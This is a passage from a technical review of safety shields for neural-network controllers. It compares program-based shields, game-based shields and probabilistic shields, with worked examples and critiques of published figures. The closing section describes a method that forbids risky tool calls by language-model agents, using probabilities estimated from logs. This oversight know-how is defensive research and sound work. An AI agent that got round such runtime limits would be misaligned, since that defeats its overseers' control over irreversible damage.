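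Shi and colleagues also counted interventions for the two weakened versions of Aegis discussed earlier. The version that did not refine the linear program intervened 390 times on average, and the version with a random threshold intervened 642 times. Their average time overheads were 2.10 and 3.99 seconds, compared with 1.28 seconds for the full method.

The rise in time is odd because an Aegis shield does the same work at every step, whatever its coefficients and threshold and whether or not it intervenes. The three versions should therefore take the same time per step. The simulations may have run for longer, for example because Shi and colleagues timed each run until the system settled. The measured overhead would then include both the shield's computing time and the extra time from slower control, and part of the advantage over the 2019 framework might also come from differences in control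 speed.

### How much performance the shield costs

A shield is meant to keep the network's performance. Zhu and colleagues compared the shielded network with the program acting alone, and the program took longer to settle on all fifteen benchmarks. The median increase was 36% more steps, on the quadcopter. The electric motor took almost the same time either way, 12.2 steps under the program and 11.9 under the shielded network, while the self-driving car took 3.5 times as long under the program, 513.6 steps against 145.9. The cart-pole and the data centre took nearly three times as long. The oscillator took 1.6 times as long, 1,135.3 steps against 693.5, although Zhu and colleagues list it among the systems where the program was slower by a factor of two or more.

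This comparison shows that the network is worth keeping, but it leaves out the eight unsafe networks' speed without a shield, so it doesn't show how much the shield slows them down. For most of them the slowdown is probably small. The pendulum's shield, for example, intervened 65 times in 1,000 runs, so at least 935 runs went exactly as they would have gone without it.

Shi and colleagues compared neural networks, with and without Aegis shields, against the linear programs alone. On average across eight systems, the unshielded networks reached a steady state in 13.3 steps, the shielded networks in 23.6, and the programs in 25.1. The shields removed 87% of the networks' speed advantage over the programs. Shi and colleagues conclude that safety reduces stability, by which they mean quick settling.

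These figures are hard to reconcile with the low intervention count. An average of 313 interventions in 1,000 runs added 10,300 steps, or about 33 steps per intervention. One intervention would then delay the system by longer than the program needs to bring it to rest from the start.

A worked example shows what an intervention normally costs. Suppose the network for the one-variable plant has learned a = −6s, which halves the state at every step, and the program is a = −2s with a threshold of 2. From s = 1, the network alone gets within 0.01 of zero in 7 steps and the program alone in 44. With the shield, the two actions differ by 4s, which is more than 2 until the state falls below 0.5. The shield therefore intervenes in the first 7 steps and then leaves the network alone, and the run takes 13 steps. The 7 interventions cost 6 steps, less than one each. (None of them was necessary, and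 a 2019 shield with the invariant from −2 to 2 would not have intervened at all.)

A shield that slows control in this way has to intervene often. Aegis intervened in fewer than a third of the runs, and the others must have settled exactly as fast as they would have without a shield. If the runs with interventions would otherwise have settled in the average time of 13 steps, the shield must have slowed them to about 46.

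Several explanations are possible:

- The average for the unshielded networks may leave out the runs that failed, or cut them short. About 79 runs in 1,000 did fail, probably from the most difficult starting states, and the shielded average would include them. This could account for the whole difference only if each rescued run took about 144 steps to settle.
- One system may dominate. A single push at the wrong moment can set a cart-pole swinging, and it may need a long time to come to rest. If all the extra steps came from one of the eight systems, each run of that system would have taken about 82 steps longer.
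- The interventions and the settling times may come from different tests, with different starting states or thresholds.

Comparing the settling times of runs with and without interventions, system by system, would show which explanation is right. The two papers' settling times also differ too much to compare directly. In the 2019 experiments, the shielded cart-pole alone took 681 steps to settle, while the eight unshielded networks of Shi and colleagues took 106 steps in total, so the papers must use different networks or different criteria for a steady state.

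If the figures are right, they weaken the case for this kind of shield on these systems. An engineer could remove the network and let the linear program control the plant, which would settle 1.5 steps later on average. Safety would then rest on the program's proof, which covers the linear model for all time, instead of on a threshold supported only by tests. The network is worth its risk only where it does something the program cannot, and settling time is a poor test of that. Networks may have an advantage in walking, racing or saving fuel, which these benchmarks do not measure.

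## Building a new shield when the plant or the safety limits change

The tests behind these figures ran each shield on the plant and safety limits that its proof assumed. Both can change in use. A robot may pick up a load, a road may get a new barrier, or an operator may reduce how far a Segway is allowed to lean. The old program and invariant may then no longer guarantee safety, in which case someone has to build a new shield.

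### Why a proof lapses

Tighter limits and a changed plant break the proof in different ways.

A tighter limit makes more states unsafe, and some of them may lie in the invariant. Take the one-variable plant with the program a = −2s and the invariant from −2 to 2, and suppose the limit drops from 2 to 1.2. The program still never leaves the old invariant, but the shield would let the network hold the state at 1.5, which is now unsafe. The certificate s² − c never increases, whatever c is, so in this example lowering c from 4 to 1.44 gives a valid invariant for the same program.

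The same method can work for any barrier certificate E of the 2019 kind. Because E never increases as the program runs, a run that starts where E is at most −k stays there, for any positive k. If some k keeps all the initial states in this smaller set and all the newly unsafe states out of it, the old program can still be used. Often no such k exists, because the old program breaks the new limit. For example, a program that swings a pendulum back from 20 degrees at 40 degrees per second is safe under a velocity limit of 90 degrees per second but not under a limit of 30.

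A change in the plant leaves the invariant clear of unsafe states, but the program may no longer keep the system inside it. Suppose the one-variable plant starts to drift faster, so that

next s = s + 0.1(2.5s + a)

With a = −2s, the state now grows by 5% per step, and a run from s = 1 passes 2 at step 15. The runtime check also fails, because it still predicts with the old equations.

The check can fail even when the plant becomes easier to control. If the plant changes to next s = s + 0.1(0.5s + a), the program shrinks the state faster than before, so its invariant still holds. But if the network proposes an action of −40 at s = 1.9, the old equations predict −1.91, which passes the check, while the plant moves to −2.005, outside the invariant. Designers can allow for small model errors in the proof by treating them as a disturbance, but a lasting change may exceed the margin they left.

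### What carries over

In the 2019 framework, the neural network stays as it is. The user supplies the new limits or the new plant equations, and the method runs again to produce a new program and invariant.

After a change, the network therefore both guides the search for a new shield and continues to control the plant. Both uses depend on its earlier training still being roughly right, and Zhu and colleagues claim only that the method handles "reasonable changes to the environment".

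They also write that new shields can be built from existing ones, but the published algorithm takes no old program as input and starts every search with all coefficients at zero. Starting from the old coefficients should save computation when the plant or the safety limits change only slightly.

### The pendulum with a 30-degree limit

Zhu and colleagues first tested a tighter safety limit. They lowered the pendulum's limits on angle and angular velocity from 90 to 30, as a Segway might require, and kept the same network and the same initial states of up to 20 degrees and 20 degrees per second. The old invariant extended into the newly unsafe region, so they synthesized a new program with a smaller invariant.

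In 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps, the network alone entered the unsafe region 41 times, but it never did with the new shield. The shield intervened in 414 of the 5 million decisions, or 0.0083%, about ten times for each failure of the network alone. As in the other benchmarks, this percentage is low partly because each run continues long after the system settles. If this pendulum settled in about 44 steps, like the one in the main experiments, the shield intervened in roughly 1% of the steps before the pendulum settled.

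The paper does not report how many of the 41 failed runs broke the angle limit and how many broke the velocity limit. The velocity limit may account for many of them. At 30 degrees per second, a pendulum needs at least two thirds of a second to return from 20 degrees to upright, and the network was trained under old limits that did not require it to recover that slowly. Some of the failures may therefore have been recoveries that were too fast rather than falls.

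### Changed plants and a new obstacle

The paper's other experiments with changed conditions used larger networks, with hidden layers of 1,200 and 900 neurons, to make each one close to optimal on the plant it was trained for. Three of the changes altered the plant, and one added an obstacle to the self-driving task. In every case, the new shield needed only one linear formula and prevented all the failures.

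| Change | Failures of the network alone in 1,000 runs | Time to build the shield | Interventions | Interventions per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, pole 0.15 m longer | 3 | 239 s | 8 | 2.7 |
| Pendulum, 0.3 kg heavier | 77 | 581 s | 8,748 | 114 |
| Pendulum, 0.15 m longer | 76 | 483 s | 7,060 | 93 |
| Self-driving, new obstacle | 203 | 392 s | 108,320 | 534 |

The cart-pole network handled its longer pole almost unaided. The heavier pendulum was harder, probably because a push changes a pendulum's angular velocity in inverse proportion to its mass, while gravity's effect does not depend on mass. If the original pendulum weighed 1 kg, each push by the network had only 77% of its old effect, so a push that had been just strong enough was now too weak.

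The paper gives no failure counts for these larger networks on the unchanged plants, so it is unclear how many of the failures the change caused. The smaller pendulum network in the main experiments failed in 60 of 1,000 runs without any change.

The obstacle is the clearest case of a network that no longer suits its task. The shield intervened 108 times per run on average. In the main experiments the self-driving car settled in about 146 steps, so if this car was similar, the program steered for around three quarters of that time. The 203 runs that would have failed without the shield cannot easily account for all the interventions, since that would mean 534 in each. Either the network kept steering the car toward the forbidden region long after a normal run would have settled, or the shield also intervened in many runs that would have been safe without it. Both are plausible for a network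 trained on an empty road.

The car was safe, but the linear program drove it much of the time. Zhu and colleagues do not report how quickly any of the changed systems settled, so the loss of performance is unknown. A shield like this is best seen as a stopgap that keeps the car safe while someone retrains the network.

### Whether re-synthesis is cheap

Training one of the larger networks took at least 1,500 seconds, so building a new shield was between 2.6 and 6.3 times faster. The advantage would be smaller with the smaller pendulum network from the main experiments, which trained in 962 seconds. Compared with that, the 581 seconds needed to build a shield for the heavier pendulum would save only 40%. A change that forces the method to split the initial states, as the 23-degree limit did, could remove the advantage altogether.

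The comparison with retraining is also unfair to re-synthesis, because retraining produces no proof. An operator who wants a guarantee has to build a new shield anyway.

The measured time also leaves out the work of finding the new plant equations, which the method needs. Zhu and colleagues had them because they chose the extra mass themselves, but outside a simulator someone has to measure it. A tighter safety limit does not require this step because the equations stay the same.

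Someone also has to notice that the plant or the limit has changed. An operator who lowers a limit knows about it, but a pendulum can become heavier without anyone realizing. The published shield already predicts the next state at every step. It doesn't compare that prediction with what the sensors then measure, but doing so could help detect such changes. In the faster-drifting version of the one-variable plant, the shield would predict that an action of −1 at s = 0.5 leads to 0.45, but it actually leads to 0.525. This discrepancy shows up well before the state gets close to the safety limit.

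Until the new shield is ready, the system runs without a valid proof. The heavier pendulum would make 58,100 decisions in that time. At the failure rates in the table, if it restarted every 50 seconds, as in the tests, it would fail 0.9 times on average before the new shield was ready. The car with the new obstacle would fail 1.6 times. A car can usually avoid this risk by stopping until the shield is ready, but a pendulum has to keep balancing.

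### Preparing for a family of specifications

If the designer knows which limits might apply, most of the work can happen before the system runs. The difficulty is the number of possible combinations of limits. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) considers a robot that sees only a square area around itself. Dividing that area into 20 by 20 cells gives 400 places where an obstacle could be, and so 2⁴⁰⁰ possible maps, which is far too many to compute a shield for each.

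They compute one shield per cell instead, by solving a safety game on a finite grid model of the robot. Each of these shields lists, for every state, all the actions that safely avoid its own cell. When the robot sees obstacles, the method combines the relevant shields in two steps:

1. For each state, keep only the actions that all the shields for the occupied cells allow.
2. Remove every action that could lead to a state with no actions left, and repeat until there are none to remove.

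The second step is necessary because an action that every separate shield allows now can lead to a state where no action satisfies all of them. Suppose a car approaches two parked lorries with a gap too narrow to drive through. The shield for the left lorry lets the car continue because it can still swerve right at the last moment, and the shield for the right lorry lets it continue because it can still swerve left. Directly in front of the lorries, no action satisfies both shields, so the method also has to remove the earlier actions that lead there, until the car turns away or brakes in time. Corsi and colleagues prove that the result is the most permissive safe controller for the combined specification, so on a given grid it is as permissive as a shield computed from scratch.

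A new shield is useful only if it covers the robot's current state, and an obstacle may come into view too late for the new shield to do so. The method therefore treats everything outside the visible square as unsafe, so each shield can keep the robot inside its own square indefinitely. If the next shield does not cover the current state, the robot keeps using the old one. The robot therefore always has a safe action, provided the obstacles do not move.

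Preparing the shields took between 3 and 19 minutes, depending on how fine the grid was. Over 70 random navigation tasks, combining them took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, up to five times faster than recomputing the whole shield. That is still slow for a robot whose model has a time step of 0.1 seconds and which, at top speed, would travel from the centre of its visible square to the edge in 2.5 seconds. The handover rule suggests a way around this, since the old shield remains valid while a computer works on the new one, though the robot might have to wait near the edge.

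The robot also sometimes got stuck and made no progress. The method handles only changes in the unsafe states. A heavier robot would invalidate all the prepared shields, and the preparation would have to start again with new equations.

### Repairing a certificate around a new obstacle

A new obstacle usually affects a small part of the state space, which makes rebuilding the whole proof look wasteful. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, start from a neural policy that has a barrier certificate of its own, so it runs without a shield. The certificate is itself a neural network. When an obstacle appears, they draw a box around it, by default five times as wide as the obstacle in each direction, and keep the old policy and certificate everywhere else. Inside the box they try three repairs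 in order of cost:

1. Keep the policy and change only the last layer of the certificate network. The conditions are then linear in the unknown weights, so linear programming can solve for them.
2. If that fails, adjust the policy inside the box as well, using the remaining violation of the conditions as the quantity to reduce.
3. If that fails too, train a new policy and certificate for the box alone.

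The linear program checks the conditions on a grid of points and adds a margin to cover the states in between. For example, if the certificate can change by at most 2 per unit of state and no state is more than 0.01 from a grid point, then keeping its value at −0.02 or less at every grid point guarantees that it is never positive in between. A final check covers runs that cross the edge of the box, where one certificate replaces the other.

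Lv and colleagues added five obstacles, one after another, to each of four simulated plants. Two of the plants, B1 and B2, are small nonlinear systems from lecture notes.

| Plant | Full retraining, first obstacle | Local repair, first obstacle | Local repair, later obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 s | 68 s | 14–15 s |
| B2 | 1,310 s | 50 s | 11–54 s |
| Mountain car | 1,114 s | 322 s | 28–29 s |
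| Pendulum | none within 7,200 s | 932 s | 83–86 s |

Full retraining failed for every obstacle after the first. Later repairs were faster mainly because they reused the previous repair's certificate. The paper's headline figure, that repair is 17.3 times faster than successful retraining, is an average of only three cases, with speedups of 3.5, 22 and 26 times. After five obstacles, the repaired policies had lost 16.2% of their reward on average.

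The paper also reports that repair beat shielding, but the shield it tested was the dynamic model predictive shielding of Banerjee and colleagues, not a verified program with a precomputed invariant. That shield simulates a backup policy and plans a recovery while the system runs. This takes a lot of computation at each step, and the total grows each time the system meets the same obstacle. Over 200 runs on B1 with three obstacles, the shield took 573 seconds and intervened 1,354 times, while the repairs took 96 seconds in total. The shielded policy succeeded in 97% of those runs and the repaired policy in all of them. The paper does not define success, so the other 3% may have ended in collisions or may not have reached their goal.

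The result depends heavily on the number of runs. If the shield's overhead per run stayed the same, repair would have taken less total time after 33 runs in the most favourable case and 180 in the least favourable. Lv and colleagues therefore claim an advantage only for obstacles that stay in place. The totals also don't show the gap before a repair is ready, which a shield that simulates at runtime doesn't have. For the pendulum's first obstacle, this gap lasted more than 15 minutes.

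The method shares some limitations with the 2019 framework. The times exclude detecting the obstacle, and the method assumes that the plant's dynamics have not changed. The proof also assumes that no initial state lies inside the repair box, so an obstacle close to the starting area must be handled another way.

### Repairing the controller itself

Another possible response to a change is to repair the controller with ReachECO, the method of Kresse and colleagues that reassigns actions cell by cell until verification succeeds. Their experiments begin with controllers that failed verification under their original specification, so they do not test a changed plant or limit. But either change can also make a previously verified controller fail verification, so the repair times give some idea of how long such a repair would take.

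For cruise control, verification and repair took 19 seconds on average when the method was given only the crash states, and 2 seconds when it was also given the losing set, the states from which a crash is already unavoidable. Without the losing set, the method has to search many steps ahead to find where braking becomes too late. If the plant or the safety limits change, the old losing set may be wrong too, so 19 seconds is probably the more relevant figure.

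ReachECO took 42 seconds to repair the car controller that had passed 1,000 simulated runs but failed verification, changing 39 cells. Repairing controllers for a spacecraft docking task took between 15 minutes and just over an hour. In the docking controller that needed the most repair, ReachECO changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

In the cruise-control experiment, Kresse and colleagues also continued training the controllers for another 200,000 steps with a reward for staying safe, which took only 47 seconds. None of the resulting controllers was safe in every test run, and for some the reward fell sharply. Fine-tuning a network after a change may therefore be much faster than training it from scratch, but it may not reliably restore safety.

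Kresse and colleagues liken a repaired controller to a sparse shield compiled into the controller. The repaired controller overrides the original policy in a fixed list of cells and needs no predictions or backup program at runtime. But the method works only for cell-based controllers, and the experiments cover systems with few state variables.

The proof also applies to only one controller. If an engineer retrains that controller, even to improve fuel economy, the verification has to start again. A 2019 shield remains valid after retraining because its proof does not depend on the network.

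## Shields built from safety games

The 2019 framework and Aegis each find one safe program first and then let the network depart from it within limits. An older method starts from the safety requirement, without a trained network or a backup program. It works out which actions can be safe in each state of a simplified, finite model, and the resulting shield allows exactly those actions.

### From a rule to a game

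Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, introduced these shields for digital circuits. Their example is the traffic-light controller at a crossing between a highway and a farm road. Such a controller may contain timers, car sensors and optimisation code that nobody can verify in full, but only a few rules matter for safety:

- The two roads never have a green light at the same time.
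- Both lights are red when an emergency vehicle approaches.
- Green never passes from one road to the other without a step in which both lights are red.

Checking the last rule requires memory, because the current lights do not show what came before. An automaton provides this memory. It has finitely many states and changes state at each time step according to what it observes. Here it has one state for each legal combination of lights (highway green, farm road green, both red) and an error state, which it enters as soon as the lights break a rule.

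The shield keeps track of the automaton's state and changes the lights only when the controller's choice would break a rule. Bloem and colleagues tested it on a controller with a planted bug. If the last car left the farm road at one rare moment, the green light switched straight from the farm road to the highway. Their tool built the shield from the three rules in a fraction of a second, and the same shield works for any controller of this crossing. They also limit how long a shield may depart from the controller after a mistake. If the controller makes another mistake within that period, the shield still enforces the rules but is no longer required to stay close to the controller.

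A traffic-light controller sets the lights directly, whereas a plant only responds to actions. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore added a finite model of the environment when they adapted the method to reinforcement learning. Their example is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. They write these rules in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with G for "always" and X for "in the next step". With steps of one second, half of the valve rule is

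G((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed))

In words, whenever the valve is open and then closes, it also stays closed for the two steps after that. The method then works as follows:

1. Translate the rules into an automaton with an error state.
2. Write a finite abstraction of the environment, which lists every way the environment might respond to each action. It may include responses that never happen, but it must not omit any that can.
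3. Combine the two into a game. Each game state pairs a state of the automaton with a state of the abstraction. The controller picks actions, an imagined opponent picks among the possible responses, and the controller loses if the automaton reaches its error state.
4. Start with all the game states except the losing ones. Remove every state in which no action is certain to lead to a remaining state, and repeat until there is nothing left to remove. The remaining states form the winning region.
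5. In each winning state, allow every action that is certain to lead to another winning state.

The game for the tank has 602 states. Its shield keeps the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres, enough to fill the tank from 94. It also holds the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds of outflow could remove 3 litres. These thresholds follow from the rules and the flow rates, and nobody set them by hand.

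Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, given the abstraction. For any action it blocks, some environment consistent with the abstraction and everything observed so far would make a violation possible after that action, whatever the controller did next. The real environment may be milder, so the shield may block actions that are actually safe. The safety guarantee also depends on the abstraction being correct. If the pump delivered 3 litres per second, the tank could go from 93 to 102 litres in three seconds, and the shield would allow it.

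### A game on the one-variable plant

The plant with the rule next s = 1.1s + 0.1a has infinitely many states, so setting up a game requires dividing its safe range, from −2 to 2, into cells. This example uses four cells of width 1, each including its lower end but not its upper end, and the three actions −3, 0 and 3. The table shows where each action can lead from any state in each cell.

| Cell | Action −3 | Action 0 | Action 3 | Allowed |
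|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to −1 | −2.5 to −1.4 | −2.2 to −1.1 | −1.9 to −0.8 | 3 |
| −1 to 0 | −1.4 to −0.3 | −1.1 to 0 | −0.8 to 0.3 | −3, 0, 3 |
| 0 to 1 | −0.3 to 0.8 | 0 to 1.1 | 0.3 to 1.4 | −3, 0, 3 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.8 to 1.9 | 1.1 to 2.2 | 1.4 to 2.5 | −3 |

Every cell has at least one safe action, so all four cells belong to the winning region. In the cell from 1 to 2, the shield blocks action 0 because it could take a state near 2 past the limit. At s = 1.1, the shield blocks both 0 and 3, although they would lead only to 1.21 and 1.51, which are safe. The game does not distinguish between states in the same cell, so an action that is dangerous anywhere in a cell is forbidden throughout it.

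Smaller cells recover most of the lost freedom. The table gives the state below which the shield allows each action for positive s.

| Cell width | Number of cells | Action 0 allowed below | Action 3 allowed below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| No grid | – | 1.82 | 1.55 |

A weaker motor shows why step 4 has to repeat. Suppose the actions are only −1, 0 and 1, with cells of width 1 again. From the cell between 1 and 2, even −1 can lead as far as 2.1, so the first round removes this cell and its mirror image. In the second round, 0 and 1 are no longer safe between 0 and 1, because both could lead into a removed cell. Only −1 remains there, since it leads to states between −0.1 and 1. No more cells drop out, and the winning region runs from −1 to 1. This is the right answer for the plant itself, because above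 s = 1 the drift is stronger than the motor, and a run that starts there eventually becomes unsafe whatever the controller does.

### Before or after the choice

Alshiekh and colleagues describe shields that act either before or after the learner chooses an action. A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, gives the learner a list of allowed actions before each choice. A post-posed shield, or post-shield, lets the learner choose any action and replaces it if it is not allowed. The 2019 framework and Aegis use post-shields.

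A post-shield can be added to a trained network without retraining it. If the network can rank its actions, the shield can replace an unsafe action with the highest-ranked safe one.

Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to handle the learner's reward when a post-shield replaces its action during training. The proposed action can receive a penalty, or it can receive the reward that the replacement earned. The second option gives the learner no incentive to stop proposing unsafe actions. A penalty does, but it doesn't guarantee that the finished policy avoids them, so the shield must stay on after training in either case.

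In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) compared pre-shielding with post-shielding on several simulated systems, two of them industrial examples, and found that pre-shielding gave better controllers. A policy that learns with the shield in place can adapt to the restrictions, but post-shielding can reduce performance because it corrects a policy that never had to plan for the corrections.

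Pre-shielding needs a learning algorithm that can choose from a changing list of actions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a Python library that connects a shield-building tool to the standard interface for reinforcement-learning environments and supports both pre- and post-shielding. With post-shielding, the user can replace a blocked action with a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action available, or the safe action with the highest value estimate from the learner.

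### How the two kinds of shield differ

The table compares a game-based shield with the 2019 framework's program and invariant.

| | Shield from a safety game | Program shield of the 2019 framework |
|---|---|---|
| States and actions | finite, or divided into cells | continuous |
| Requirement | rules about whole sequences of states and actions | a set of unsafe states |
| Role of the network | none | the program imitates it |
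| Freedom left to the network | every action that is safe in the abstraction | every action that stays in one program's invariant |
| Replacement action | any allowed action | the program's action |
| Main cost | the size of the abstraction | the search for a program and its proof |

Temporal logic can express rules about timing, such as the valve rule, under which whether the valve may close now depends on when it last opened. No set of water levels captures that dependence. The 2019 framework could in principle handle the rule with an extra state variable that counts the seconds since the last switch, but the variable would reset to zero at every switch, and such jumps are hard to describe with the polynomials used in the proof.

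The 2019 safety proof holds for any network, but the program is fitted to the network it imitates, and so is the region in which the network may act. A network retrained to drive differently may therefore trigger many more interventions. A game-based shield, by contrast, allows the same actions whichever network it guards.

Neither kind of shield is always more permissive. At s = 1.1, the four-cell shield allows only −3, whereas a 2019 shield with the invariant from −2 to 2 would allow any action from −32.1 to 7.9. If the solver had returned the invariant from −1 to 1 instead, the 2019 shield would block 0 at s = 0.95, where the four-cell shield allows it. A game-based shield can block safe actions because it merges nearby states, and a program shield can do so because its invariant covers only states from which one particular program is provably safe, though another program might be safe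 from more.

The 2019 search may run forever without showing whether a safe program exists, whereas solving a finite game always terminates. If the game's winning region is empty, no controller can guarantee safety in that abstraction, though a finer abstraction might give a different result.

### Whether abstractions are too coarse or too large

Zhu and colleagues argue that game-based shields do not suit continuous plants because a finite abstraction is typically either too coarse to be useful or too large to analyse. They add that automated abstraction tools often take hours even for simple systems with four variables.

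A coarse grid can make a shield useless. The rover from the Simplex example travels at 10 metres per second and can slow by 5 metres per second every second, so each 0.1-second time step of braking takes 0.5 metres per second off its speed. If the speed cells are 1 metre per second wide, a braking rover in the cell from 9 to 10 moves to a speed between 8.5 and 9.5, and may still be in the same cell. The game is solved for the worst case at every step, in which the rover brakes forever without slowing down. Every state in that cell is therefore lost, however far away the obstacle is, even though the rover needs only 10.5 metres to stop from 10 metres per second in the discrete-time model.

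Speed cells of 0.5 metres per second, with a separate cell for standing still, solve this problem. The width of the position cells then determines how cautious the shield is. With 1-metre cells, a rover that moves only 5 centimetres may cross into the next cell, so the worst case counts a full metre for each of the 20 braking steps, and the shield starts braking 20 metres from the obstacle instead of 10.5. With half-metre cells it starts at 15 metres, and with 10-centimetre cells at 11. The 10-centimetre grid needs about 21,000 cells for 100 metres of road, which is small for a computer, so a plant with two variables can use a grid fine enough to avoid most of the extra caution.

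The stronger part of the objection concerns the size of the grid. The eight-car platoon has 16 variables, so even a very coarse grid with ten cells per variable has 10¹⁶ cells, which would take 10 petabytes to store at one byte each. The 2019 framework proved a program for this platoon safe in under three minutes.

Later work on continuous systems supports the same division. Corsi and colleagues prepare shields in advance, which took minutes, and combine them when obstacles appear. Their grid abstractions include every possible movement of the simulated robot, so the guarantee covers the continuous model.

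In 2023, Brorholt and colleagues went further and built shields for hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with sudden jumps. In one example, a player may hit a bouncing ball every 0.1 seconds if it is at least 4 metres up. The ball loses a random 3% to 15% of its speed at each bounce, and the player must keep it from coming to rest. No algorithm can decide for every hybrid system which cells are reachable from which, so the method simulates the system from evenly spaced points in each cell, 16 in one illustration, and records where the runs end.

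An abstraction that includes too many movements makes the shield block harmless actions, but one built by sampling can miss a movement, and the shield may then allow a dangerous action. Brorholt and colleagues therefore claim strong statistical evidence of safety, not a proof.

*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) turns the method into an automatic tool for almost any system that a user can simulate, including models that call ordinary C code. The 2023 version sampled random effects at regular intervals, as if they were extra state variables, but someone had to program this for each model. The tool draws them at random instead, so it can miss a rare one. Suppose the one-variable plant has a disturbance that shifts the state by up to 0.2 in either direction, with all values equally likely. From just below s = 2, the action −3 leads to about 1.9 before the disturbance,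 so an upward shift of more than 0.1 makes the state unsafe. With four sample points in the cell from 1 to 2 and one draw for each, the tool would miss this and call the action safe 75% of the time. With 20 draws for each point, that falls to about 0.3%. The user chooses the number of draws and can test the finished shield in further simulations.

The tool also reduces the storage that a fine grid needs. Neighbouring cells often allow the same actions, so the tool merges them into larger blocks and stores the result as a decision tree. The four-cell shield shrinks to three cases: only 3 is allowed below −1, every action is allowed from −1 to 1, and only −3 is allowed above 1. Merging happens after the game is solved, so it does not reduce the computation needed to solve it. The user can reduce that computation by leaving out variables that do not affect safety, but omitting one that does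 can make the shield unsound.

The 2019 objection is therefore too strong for small plants, even those with random or discontinuous dynamics. When a plant has 16 interacting variables that all matter to safety, the objection still holds for any method that divides the whole state space into a uniform grid. If a plant's parts interact only loosely, a designer can sometimes build a separate shield for each part. Pranger and Könighofer cite such work on systems with several agents.

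No published study appears to test both kinds of shield on the same benchmark. The experiments on the 2019 framework and Aegis include no game-based shield, and Brorholt and colleagues compared different placements of their own shield. The pendulum with a 23-degree limit would make a good test, because its two variables suit a grid and the 2019 framework already has a proof for it. If both shields guarded the same network, their intervention counts would show whether the grid or the invariant restricts it more.

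### Speed limits, recurring goals and hidden states

Recent work extends the games to requirements and settings that the 2019 framework does not cover. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) presents shields that limit a vehicle's speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) using a record of its positions. If the last three positions are 0, 3 and 5, the speed fell from 3 to 2 per step, so the acceleration is −1. Checking a limit on acceleration therefore requires three consecutive positions, and checking a limit on jerk requires four.

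A game whose states are short histories of positions can handle such limits directly, but the number of histories grows very quickly. Cano and colleagues show that the shield can store one position fewer than the limit involves, because the position it is about to allow is the last one. They prove that in general it cannot store fewer. They also solve for the limits in order, starting with position and speed, and discard histories that are already unsafe before considering acceleration.

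On a 40 by 40 grid with limits up to jerk, the direct method took 39.7 seconds, the version with shorter histories 1.9 seconds and the level-by-level version 1.4 seconds. On a grid of 540 by 120, only the level-by-level version finished within the one-minute limit, in 24.3 seconds. All three methods failed with a faster car and slightly looser limits, because nothing could be discarded at the lower levels.

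Requirements that something good keeps happening, for example that a robot always returns to its charger, are harder to shield than requirements that only forbid things. The robot can put off charging at any single step without breaking the rule, but not forever, so a fixed list of allowed actions is either too strict or lets the robot postpone charging indefinitely.

Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) solve this in *Follow the STARs* for policies that choose actions at random with learned probabilities. Their shield sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero. For a required action, it counts how often the robot could have taken the action but didn't, and adds that count times a number γ to the action's probability. It then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose a robot turns towards its charger with probability 0.1 at a junction, and γ is 0.1. After ten visits without the turn,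 the probability is (0.1 + 1)/(1 + 1), or 0.55. The shield also removes any action whose probability falls to a chosen threshold, which eventually forces the turn. An operator can raise γ during the run if the battery is low. They demonstrated the shield on a simulated robot in a grid world.

A shield built from a safety game usually needs the exact current state as input, as in the 2019 framework. If sensors show only part of the state, the shield has to track every state the system might be in and allow only actions that are safe in all of them. The number of possible sets of states grows exponentially with the number of states. A grid of 64 squares has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ non-empty sets of squares, while a quarter of it, with 16 squares, has 65,535. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) therefore divides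 the environment into parts and builds a shield for each. Every part also includes the squares just across its border, so that control can pass safely from one shield to the next. Agents using these shields stayed safe in environments about a hundred times larger than earlier model-based methods could handle.

### Shields that limit a probability

Many environments are random, and a safety game that assumes the worst possible luck may forbid nearly every action. TempestPy can instead compute the risk of each action, meaning the probability of a violation if the controller takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. The shield allows actions whose risk is below a limit, such as a 5% chance of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps. If no action qualifies, it allows the least risky one.

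The limit applies to each action separately, so the risk of a whole run can be much higher. A learner that takes an immediate 5% risk at each of 20 steps has a 64% chance of at least one violation. Pranger and Könighofer also say users must still supply a model of the environment, in a specialised language that few reinforcement-learning practitioners know. TempestPy generates these models only for a family of small grid worlds.

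Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, estimate the probabilities from logs. Their controllers are AI agents built on language models, which act by calling software tools and can do irreversible damage, such as deleting a database. Engineers describe the situation with a few yes-or-no facts, for example whether the agent is inside a protected directory, and list the possible outcomes of each type of call. The method then proceeds as follows:

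1. Count in the logs how often each call led to each outcome in each situation.
2. Surround these frequencies with a margin that is wider where there are fewer examples.
3. Compute the highest probability of harm within a fixed number of calls, for the worst agent the shield would permit and the worst probabilities within the margins.
4. If this probability is too high, forbid the call whose removal reduces the risk most for the least loss of usefulness, and repeat from step 3.

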